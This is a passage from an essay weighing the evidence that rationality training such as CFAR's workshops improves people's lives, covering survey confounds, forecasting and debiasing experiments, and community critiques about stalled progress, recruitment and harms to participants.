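The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, though most people say one can't tell. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. The share who got it right rose from 34 per cent before the workshop to 43 per cent afterwards. The effect size was 0.19, the same as for happiness, but only the happiness result was statistically significant, because that test compared each person with their own earlier answer, which is much more sensitive. The puzzle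 result is compatible with either a useful improvement in this kind of reasoning or no improvement.

### The arithmetic of new techniques

The result most relevant to learning an art is how often people found techniques that helped them. Before the workshop, participants reported trying a new technique about every 30 days, and 31 per cent of those worked, which implies one useful technique every 97 days (30 divided by 0.31). A year later, they reported trying one every 22 days, and 39 per cent worked, which implies one every 56 days. When asked directly how often they found a useful technique, they reported one every 98 days before the workshop and every 59 days after.

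The match doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because Keys defines the success rate as techniques acquired per technique tried. Multiplying that rate by the number tried gives roughly the number acquired, whether or not the answers were true. Even if CFAR had measured the success rate separately, agreement would only show that people had described themselves consistently. Someone who left a workshop expecting techniques to help could report both more attempts and more successes, as could someone who had got over a bad year and never attended a workshop.

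Participants did not hear about new techniques more often than before. If their answers are accurate, they were making better use of the ones they did hear about, which is a good result for a course that can't teach every useful technique.

### Other explanations for the gains

Keys discussed four ways in which the study could have found these improvements without the workshop having caused them.

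Almost all the results rely on people's descriptions of themselves. Keys argued that a person's tendency to flatter themselves should affect both surveys equally and cancel out. That argument fails if the workshop changes people's idea of a good answer, and he conceded that it probably had for two measures. CFAR teaches people to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful, then surveys them on whether they do. The two largest gains in the table, on a scale that includes planning for obstacles and on finding emotions helpful, are therefore among the least trustworthy. CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, which would have been a better check, but those results were not ready.

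About a third of the original group did not answer the second survey. If none of those people had changed, the true effects would be 69 per cent of the published ones, so the effect on happiness would fall from 0.19 to 0.13 and the effect on work satisfaction from 0.36 to 0.25. Keys thought this too pessimistic. He combined the measures that had improved into one score and found that people who answered late, after several reminders, had gained nearly as much as most of those who answered early. For the last two workshops, CFAR kept reminding people until 88 per cent had replied, and the average gain was the same as in the whole sample. These checks make it unlikely that missing answers created most of the effect.

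Survey averages can't show whether a small number of people were badly harmed. An average over 135 people could rise even if one or two had become seriously ill, and people who became ill might well have ignored the survey. When CFAR announced its return in September 2025, it advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, because there was some evidence that workshops like its own could trigger an episode.

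Participants might also have improved without the workshop. Keys pointed out that most of these traits don't rise during people's twenties. Conscientiousness does, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, against 0.24 in the study. People who pay for a rationality workshop may be improving faster than their peers, so he also checked whether older participants had started with better scores overall, and found almost no relationship. The gap between the two surveys varied from about six months to a year and a half, and people with longer gaps had not improved more, which is decent evidence against steady growth.

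It is weaker evidence against a quick recovery. This seems to me the most serious of the four problems, because people often seek help when life is going badly.

People who sign up at a low point tend to see their lives improve whatever they do, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A person who signed up because they felt stuck might have recovered within six months, and waiting another six would add nothing. Keys replied that many people sign up months ahead, which gives them time to recover before the first survey. He also asked CFAR's staff whether participants tend to arrive at a high or a low point. The five who answered gave an average of 0.4 on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high), and all stressed that they were guessing.

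A comparison group would have helped even without random assignment. One reader suggested using people who had wanted to come but couldn't make the dates. CFAR had considered surveying LessWrong readers or rejected applicants but decided against it for this study.

Even a perfect control group would not solve the psychotherapy problem. Keys counted every benefit of attending as an effect of the workshop, including making a new friend or volunteering for CFAR afterwards. *The January 2013 CFAR workshop* reported a large and lasting benefit after a year, but cautioned that its author lived in Berkeley and had had many chances to stay in touch with CFAR. To find out whether the techniques matter, CFAR would have to compare its workshop with an equally sociable retreat that taught something else.

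The 2025 and 2026 workshops have not settled any of this. When CFAR announced its return, it said it had not yet worked out what data to collect or how to discern its impact on people.

### Forecasting and debiasing experiments

Researchers outside the community have run better-controlled tests of much narrower training. The strongest results come from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In 2013, CFAR was excited about the project and planned to use it to get ratings of its own.

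Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Some volunteers, chosen at random, first took a course on reasoning about probability, which lasted less than an hour and taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events have happened. Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that the course improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over untrained volunteers in each of four years.

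That gain is small, but it is in epistemic rationality, on questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. Forecasters can't improve their scores by wanting to look rational. Over enough questions, forecasting might serve as one of Yudkowsky's organisational tests, at least for jobs that consist of making predictions.

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge, Haewon Yoon, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues tested two ways to reduce biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). Participants either played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback, or watched an instructional video. The games reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two months later. The videos reduced it by about 19 per cent both times. These percentages come from tests of the biases that the training had explained,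 so they don't measure how people behave when nobody is testing them.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge (2019) looked at that question in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Graduate students played a debiasing game either before or after they worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told them the case was connected to the game. Those who had already played were less likely to choose the inferior option that a biased reading of the evidence favoured. The case was still a classroom exercise, but much closer to an ordinary decision.

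Such tests are rare. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), a review by Johan Korteling, Jasmin Gerritsma and Alexander Toet, found only twelve adequate studies that checked people at least two weeks after training. Only one of these looked at whether the benefit carried over to a different kind of task. The review concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

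Short training can therefore make people better at a specific kind of judgement, and some of the improvement lasts. The experiments also show that a randomised test of epistemic training is practical when the course is short and the outcome isn't self-reported. They aren't evidence that CFAR's workshops work, because those teach mostly different skills.

### Alexander and Falkovich

The argument over practical benefits is older than any of these data. On 9 April 2009, the day after Yudkowsky posted *Mandatory Secret Identities*, the blogger Scott Alexander answered it with *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*. By extreme rationality he meant the techniques people learn through deliberate study on sites like LessWrong, beyond the good sense of an intelligent, scientifically literate person. He had seen many readers credit these techniques with clarity of mind, which he valued too, but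 very few who could point to success in the world. He also did not find that successful people in history had tended to formally study rationality. He suspected that akrasia, the failure to do what one knows one ought to do, held people back more than bad reasoning did, and a better method of working out what to do is little help with that.

Jacob Falkovich, another blogger, replied in December 2019 with *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* He asked readers to imagine a world where people play basketball but have forgotten that they can train at it, and so think of skill as fixed. If a few of them began to practise, the best players would for a long time still be tall, gifted people who had never practised. A sceptic could wrongly conclude from this that practice was useless.

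Falkovich's comparison answers the argument from successful people, since talent and luck could easily hide the benefits of a little training, but it doesn't show that rationality training has any benefits. The 2015 study fits either view. Participants reported being more satisfied with their work and better at finishing projects, as Falkovich would hope, but they earned no more than before, though one year may be too short for income to change. The basketball players in his story can also see within a second or two whether the ball went in, an advantage that CFAR's participants lack.

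## The dispute over how far the art has come, and why

People who know CFAR well disagree about how much it achieved. Salamon thinks the workshops did a lot of good, though less than she had hoped. In CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post, she wrote that many guests had told her a workshop was the first place they had made friends since college, ten or more years earlier. Some people went on to work at MIRI or to help found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. She also credits CFAR with spreading ideas such as double crux and TAPs among rationalists and effective altruists.

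Others praised CFAR in comments on its restart announcement. A former employee credited it with their self-confidence and with learning to be on time. Someone who had attended a workshop ten years earlier said it finally got them to act, and that they began properly studying how to contribute to AI capabilities. They now think this effect was bad, so a workshop can change what people do without helping them choose well.

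A good retreat that taught no techniques could also lead to friendships and careers. Salamon doesn't accept that these are a side benefit, because she thinks conversations deep enough to change a person are close to what rationality is. But even she wrote that the curriculum was "fairly cool" and "didn't feedback its way to superpowers". A guest who had enjoyed a free workshop in Prague in 2022 thought the techniques were much like those of a time-management course, with some group coaching added. Most of the dispute is about why the art hasn't advanced further.

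### Reading in place of practice

Yudkowsky partly blamed himself. In his preface to the 2015 book edition of the Sequences, he wrote that his biggest mistake was not realising that the hard part of learning this way of thinking is working out how to practise it, and that he had concentrated on the theory instead. He had also chosen impressive, abstract problems as examples, although people find it easier to practise on things close to their own lives, and had written too much about belief and too little about action. He said CFAR was working to fix the biggest mistake. He still thought the essays had helped a surprising number of people, though not reliably.

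Patri Friedman (2010), in *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction*, had already made a harsher complaint. He thought LessWrong was probably harming readers who wanted to get better at achieving their goals. To do that, he argued, people mostly have to force their attention onto the tasks that matter, and a stream of entertaining posts gives them practice at being distracted. He added that they think of the reading as self-improvement, so they feel less need to do anything else. He borrowed the productivity writer Merlin Mann's joke that joining an online group about productivity is like "buying a chair about jogging".

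Friedman wanted local groups that met in person under a paid coach, did exercises they could use at once, and felt more like going to the gym than meeting friends at a bar. When commenters said that they read the site for fun or to learn about biases, he added a clarification that he objected to neither and denied only that the reading would make them more effective. He cited research holding that people need deliberate practice to acquire expertise. Such practice takes effort, isn't enjoyable in itself, and often consists of exercises chosen by a coach. He thought that reading LessWrong was too much fun to qualify. He based his claim that readers mistake the site for self-improvement on his own experience and that of friends he had asked. He had kept the argument short on purpose because he thought clever people already talked too much and did too little.

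Within two years, CFAR was offering much of what Yudkowsky had asked for, including paid instructors and practical exercises. The measured gains were modest, so a lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. It could still be a large part, because a CFAR workshop lasts four and a half days, and rationality may take regular practice, just as getting fit takes going to the gym every week.

### The wrong people in the wrong city

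A 2017 essay, *The Craft & The Community*, took its title from Yudkowsky's 2009 series and quoted his call to go forth and create the art. Its author complained that the community had overlooked the job, "like a homeless man we try to avoid eye contact with". He thought the median member was about as successful as they would have been without ever discovering the community. He had no comparison group to support this claim, and he labelled the essay speculation.

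He first blamed the membership, arguing that the Sequences attracted people who like to read and debate before they act, and that these people reinforce the habit in one another when enough of them gather. He also thought volunteer projects suffered because the leader got nearly all the credit, so others had little reason to do the dull work and the leader ended up doing that too.

Then many of the most committed people moved to Berkeley, where rents are very high. The author imagined a software engineer who moves there from Ohio to help improve the world and takes a job at Facebook to pay his living costs. Work, commuting and chores take up 94 of his 112 waking hours each week. He is tired for the other 18, and he stops writing his blog. High costs also pressed organisations to sell something quickly. The author suspected that this was why CFAR had produced so little applied rationality,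 but said he lacked the inside information to be sure.

One commenter, who lived in the area, asked who would live in Berkeley and drive to Facebook. Another made a more damaging objection, that the essay dwelt on outside pressures and hardly mentioned what anyone had tried to build. This commenter compared it to telling a boss who asks why there is no rocket that the team had a bad dynamic. That may be true, but the boss also needs to know what the team did and why it failed. The commenter suspected that the real difficulty was organisational. The Sequences are almost entirely about improving one person's judgement, so there was no reason to expect them to produce groups that could get things done. The author replied that there were few failures to examine because most members had never tried to build the rocket. He said they were space enthusiasts who admired whoever described space travel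 most vividly.

Commenters in the thread also discussed MetaMed, a failed medical start-up founded by rationalists. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had worked on it, thought it absurd to conclude from its failure that rationalists are bad at business, since most start-ups fail.

The author had already begun his own remedy, a community called Kernel in the cheaper city of Manchester. It seems to have gone badly within months. A housemate declared the project doomed in the comments, reporting that others had moved out without warning and owed him about £3,000 in rent and bills. They disputed the sum and accused him of opposing the project all along. One quarrel in a shared house is weak evidence about a whole community. But the essay had cited people walking out on leases as an example of what the Bay Area does to them, and a similar dispute had now broken out in Manchester.

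### Feedback that rewarded the wrong classes

Salamon (2022), in *Comment reply*, offered an explanation that depends much less on location, though she called it personal guesswork. In her account, CFAR kept a class if the staff were convinced it was useful and if students liked it and seemed changed by it in ways the staff approved of. CFAR also looked for such changes months or years later, but she thought it gave too little weight to whether the class had helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world.

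She thought this could happen without anyone choosing it. Testing a class on real work takes time, may bring unwelcome results, and impresses nobody, whereas an instructor who adjusts a class until the students love it is rewarded that afternoon. Over time, the attention of both the instructor and the group shifts towards pleasing students.

Salamon had hoped that the students' goals of doing better at their studies, careers or relationships would correct this. But people can feel they are making progress toward many such goals by getting better at influencing others or themselves. A scientist, for example, can learn to earn a good reputation without learning to do better science. She concluded that a technique needs testing on tasks that depend on understanding the physical world, such as programming, woodwork or mathematics.

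Her main example is internal double crux, a technique she developed for settling a disagreement within one person. She based it on what mathematically minded people do when they have checked a textbook proof and accept the theorem, but it doesn't yet feel true. They argue with themselves until they can see why it has to be. Salamon ran many people through a 90-minute version about the dangers of AI. They held a conversation between what they believed in the abstract and what they really expected to happen, and tried to reach a view they could hold wholeheartedly.

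She meant the technique to help people think, and told herself she wasn't trying to persuade them. But she gave it a prominent place in two workshop programmes, one for computer scientists and one for MIRI's summer fellows, largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. She now suspects people often used it to talk themselves out of doubts they couldn't put into words, including some that were right.

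One of them was a man Salamon calls Bob, who had burnt out badly while trying to work directly on AI safety. After a session of internal double crux with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He went back to the work and burnt out badly again about a year later. Salamon has several similar stories about different people and different inner disagreements. They led her to think that the technique often helped people convince themselves of whatever they had some other motive to believe.

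Bob might have gone back and burnt out even without the session, and Salamon didn't count the people it helped. Her account of why she promoted the technique is better evidence, since she was describing her own, unflattering reasons.

Concern about AI affected more than this one class. From 2018 to 2020, the workshops for computer scientists served partly to recruit for MIRI, whose research was secret. Salamon wanted guests to judge MIRI by the quality of thinking they saw, so she tried to make the workshops impressive. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks and often kept quiet about opinions that might look foolish or went against MIRI's orthodoxy. She thinks this made it harder for anyone there to have a real conversation.

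This complicates the advice in "Go Forth" to develop the art while attempting something difficult. Salamon had such a task, making AI safer, and cared about it intensely. But nobody could tell within a few years whether a class had helped with that, while she could see by the end of a workshop whether it had won people over. A goal outside rationality can guide people only if they find out in time whether they are getting closer to it. The advice worked better where results came sooner. Some programmes that supported MIRI's researchers showed which techniques helped with research, and a version of Focusing (a method for putting a vague bodily feeling into words) became better regarded at CFAR as a result.

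In a comment on CFAR's announcement, a former colleague of Salamon's wrote that rationalists had aimed to be faster than science but often fell short of the standards of a reasonably healthy scientific field. He said that if he returned to the work, he would get the basics right before attempting anything superhuman.

### Problems that serve a purpose

Michael "Valentine" Smith, one of CFAR's founders, argued in *Irrationality is Socially Strategic* (2026) that the obstacle lies in the learner. According to Smith, when a personal problem resists every attempt to solve it, it is usually helping the person socially, and they can't see this because seeing it would spoil the benefit. People who learn that an optical illusion is making them drive badly correct for it, but someone who keeps joining a gym and giving up may be enjoying the sympathy and companionship that come with each new attempt.

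He proposed three steps:

1. Develop inner privacy. The person makes a habit of keeping new insights about themselves to themselves for a while. If they expect to tell everyone at once, they can't afford to notice anything embarrassing.
2. Look for the social payoff. They ask what they might be gaining from the problem. A woman who is often upset around her boyfriend might notice that he does what she wants more readily when she is.
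3. Change the incentives. The failed gym-goer could start exercising without telling anyone, so that there is no companionship to be had from giving up.

Smith said that he and others often use these tools and that "anecdotally they're quite potent". His only argument that nearly all such problems are social was that he could think of hardly any exceptions.

Commenters disputed Smith's claim that the truth can be a handicap in social life. His example was a man who approaches a woman and does better if he assumes she probably likes him. One commenter answered that the men he had seen succeed don't assume this, but aren't worried that she might not like them. Another had for a time written down how likely he thought each of his messages on a dating site was to get a reply. Most got none, and he didn't think the practice had made him less confident. He argued that a man who knows he has a 5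 per cent chance learns nothing bad about himself from a refusal. If so, accurate beliefs needn't make people less confident, though Smith could answer that many people haven't learned to hold them so calmly.

The theory is also hard to test. Smith wrote that someone whose inner privacy is good enough should feel a flash of recognition when they find the payoff. If they feel nothing, he can say that their privacy wasn't good enough, so a failed search can't count against the theory. Yudkowsky used the term "fake explanation" for an account that fits whatever happens. The third step is easier to check, since people who keep abandoning exercise could try it secretly and see whether they last longer.

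One reader worried that the ideas might hurt people under heavy social pressure. Smith said he had tested them only a little in such cases. In 2019 he had taught a large group a much cruder version, which he called a frontal assault on self-deception. He said most of the effects over the following year were extremely positive, but one woman became suicidal again and took months to recover. He blamed the people around her, who had pressed her for weeks to use the tools, and said she recovered once they stopped. He thinks the new version is much harder to misuse, but he warned readers not to start a cult in which people push one another to give up their problems.

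### Harm

Sabien objected to the revived workshops because he did not trust some of the staff to look after people in a vulnerable state. In a comment on CFAR's announcement, he wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. Participants spend days away from home, reconsidering their goals and habits among higher-status instructors. He said he had seen some staff put participants' interests second, third or lower, behind aims they often didn't disclose. He estimated that this wasn't a problem for at least 95 per cent of participants.

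He gave no details, saying he was being as specific as he could. One commenter replied that nobody can answer an accusation without details, and that this one would hang over CFAR for years.

Salamon denied the charge. She said that she had always felt a duty of care, and had generally told guests when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. A colleague backed her, though he criticised one aspect of the recruiting workshops. About a quarter of the programme was Circling, an intimate form of group conversation, and the staff were also assessing the guests as possible hires. He found it callous to support someone through deep personal conversations and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, to reject them. But he knew of no case in which the staff had exploited or mistreated anyone there.

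Salamon did admit that she had hurt people in another way, by trying to reason with parts of their minds that couldn't cope with outside pressure, though most of these people weren't guests at the standard workshops. She also suspected that a number of guests had suffered subtle damage to their skills or outlook that neither they nor CFAR could easily detect.

Another commenter asked why training in telling what is real should ever be followed by psychosis. Salamon knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes at or soon after a workshop, among about 1,800 people who had attended long events. One of the two people had taken cannabis at the workshop. She also knew of one episode among people who had been accepted but hadn't yet attended. These counts include only the cases she had heard about, and they can't show whether workshops raise the risk without knowing how many people were waiting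 to attend and for how long.

Far worse things have happened in other groups around the rationalist community. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected to those groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan thinks the Sequences implicitly promise a powerful art that will solve readers' problems and admit them to the small elite who will shape the future. That promise appeals most to people in serious trouble. When they arrive, they find ordinary people with no mental tricks beyond basic statistics and a good therapy workbook. Some then look for a person or group that claims to have the real thing.

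Yudkowsky promised less than this in "Go Forth", where he listed large parts of the art that didn't exist. A desperate reader could easily pay more attention to the essays' ambition than to that list.

Brennan found that groups tended to stay healthy when they worked on something outside themselves. People at Benton House, an early group home for rationalists, described learning to drive and getting a first programming job. At Leverage Research, where Geoff Anders had developed some of the ideas behind goal factoring, the team that launched a cryptocurrency coped fairly well. Other teams spent up to ten hours at a time analysing one another's minds, and some came to believe in demons. The worst case was the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths. Brennan's interviewees thought its members acted on an unusual theory of decision-making, under which they should always escalate when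 threatened.

Ten interviews can't show whether rationalists form abusive groups more often than other people do, and one interviewee thought the rationalist groups were merely more interesting. Brennan treats CFAR as an apparent exception, since it taught people about their own minds without becoming anything like Leverage. CFAR usually tested new techniques for about an hour and kept those that seemed to make workshop guests happier and better off. Salamon blames much the same way of choosing techniques for CFAR's failure to get further. Both could be right, because a class that leaves people happier is unlikely to be abusive but may not improve their thinking.

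### Salamon's new rules

In the fundraising post, Salamon explained how CFAR would now try to avoid its old mistakes. In the past, many staff worked more than 60 hours a week and made other sacrifices for the cause. Now that all the instructors are very part-time, they don't depend on CFAR for their income or sense of purpose, so it should be easier for them to admit that something isn't working, or to close CFAR.

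Instructors are also supposed to give up any claim to authority. They have spent longer testing the classes than the guests have, but they should ask guests to try only habits that make sense to the guests. Salamon, who wrote that she was speaking from experience, worries that guests who get used to obeying strange instructions about their own minds for the sake of some distant benefit to the world will be easy for a cult leader to exploit.

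Her central principle is that nobody should make large sacrifices for CFAR without being able to see whether the results are worth it to them. This covers staff, guests and donors, and it rules out asking people to suffer now because that might help with AI later. If CFAR can't follow the principle, she intends to find a way to make that possible or shut CFAR down. She would also close it rather than return to the old way of raising money. She says these are her current intentions, and that she will review them every three months and announce any change.

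Sabien had already said he wouldn't put much weight on such assurances, because he had heard Salamon say before that she had understood and fixed the problems. Salamon's evidence so far is that the November 2025 workshop felt different. She was relaxed around the participants, and another instructor reported liking them for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. The participants gave warm reviews. This is some reason to think people were treated better, but staff and participants had liked many of the old classes too.
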